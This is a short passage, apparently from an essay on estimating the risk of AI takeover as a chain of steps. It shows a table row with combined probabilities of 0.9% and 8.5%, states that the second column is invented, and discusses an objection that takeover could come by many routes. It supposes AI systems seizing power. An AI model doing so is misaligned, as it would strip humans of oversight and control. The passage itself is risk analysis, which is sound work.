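| **All five** | **0.9%** | **8.5%** |

The right-hand column is invented, and none of its changes is extreme, but together they multiply the risk by nine. Another reader objected that many companies will build many systems, so a takeover could happen in several ways, and a single chain of steps would miss some of them. Past research projects offer some guidance on the first step. The third step matters as much as any other, but the only relevant cases so far are systems much weaker than the ones in question.
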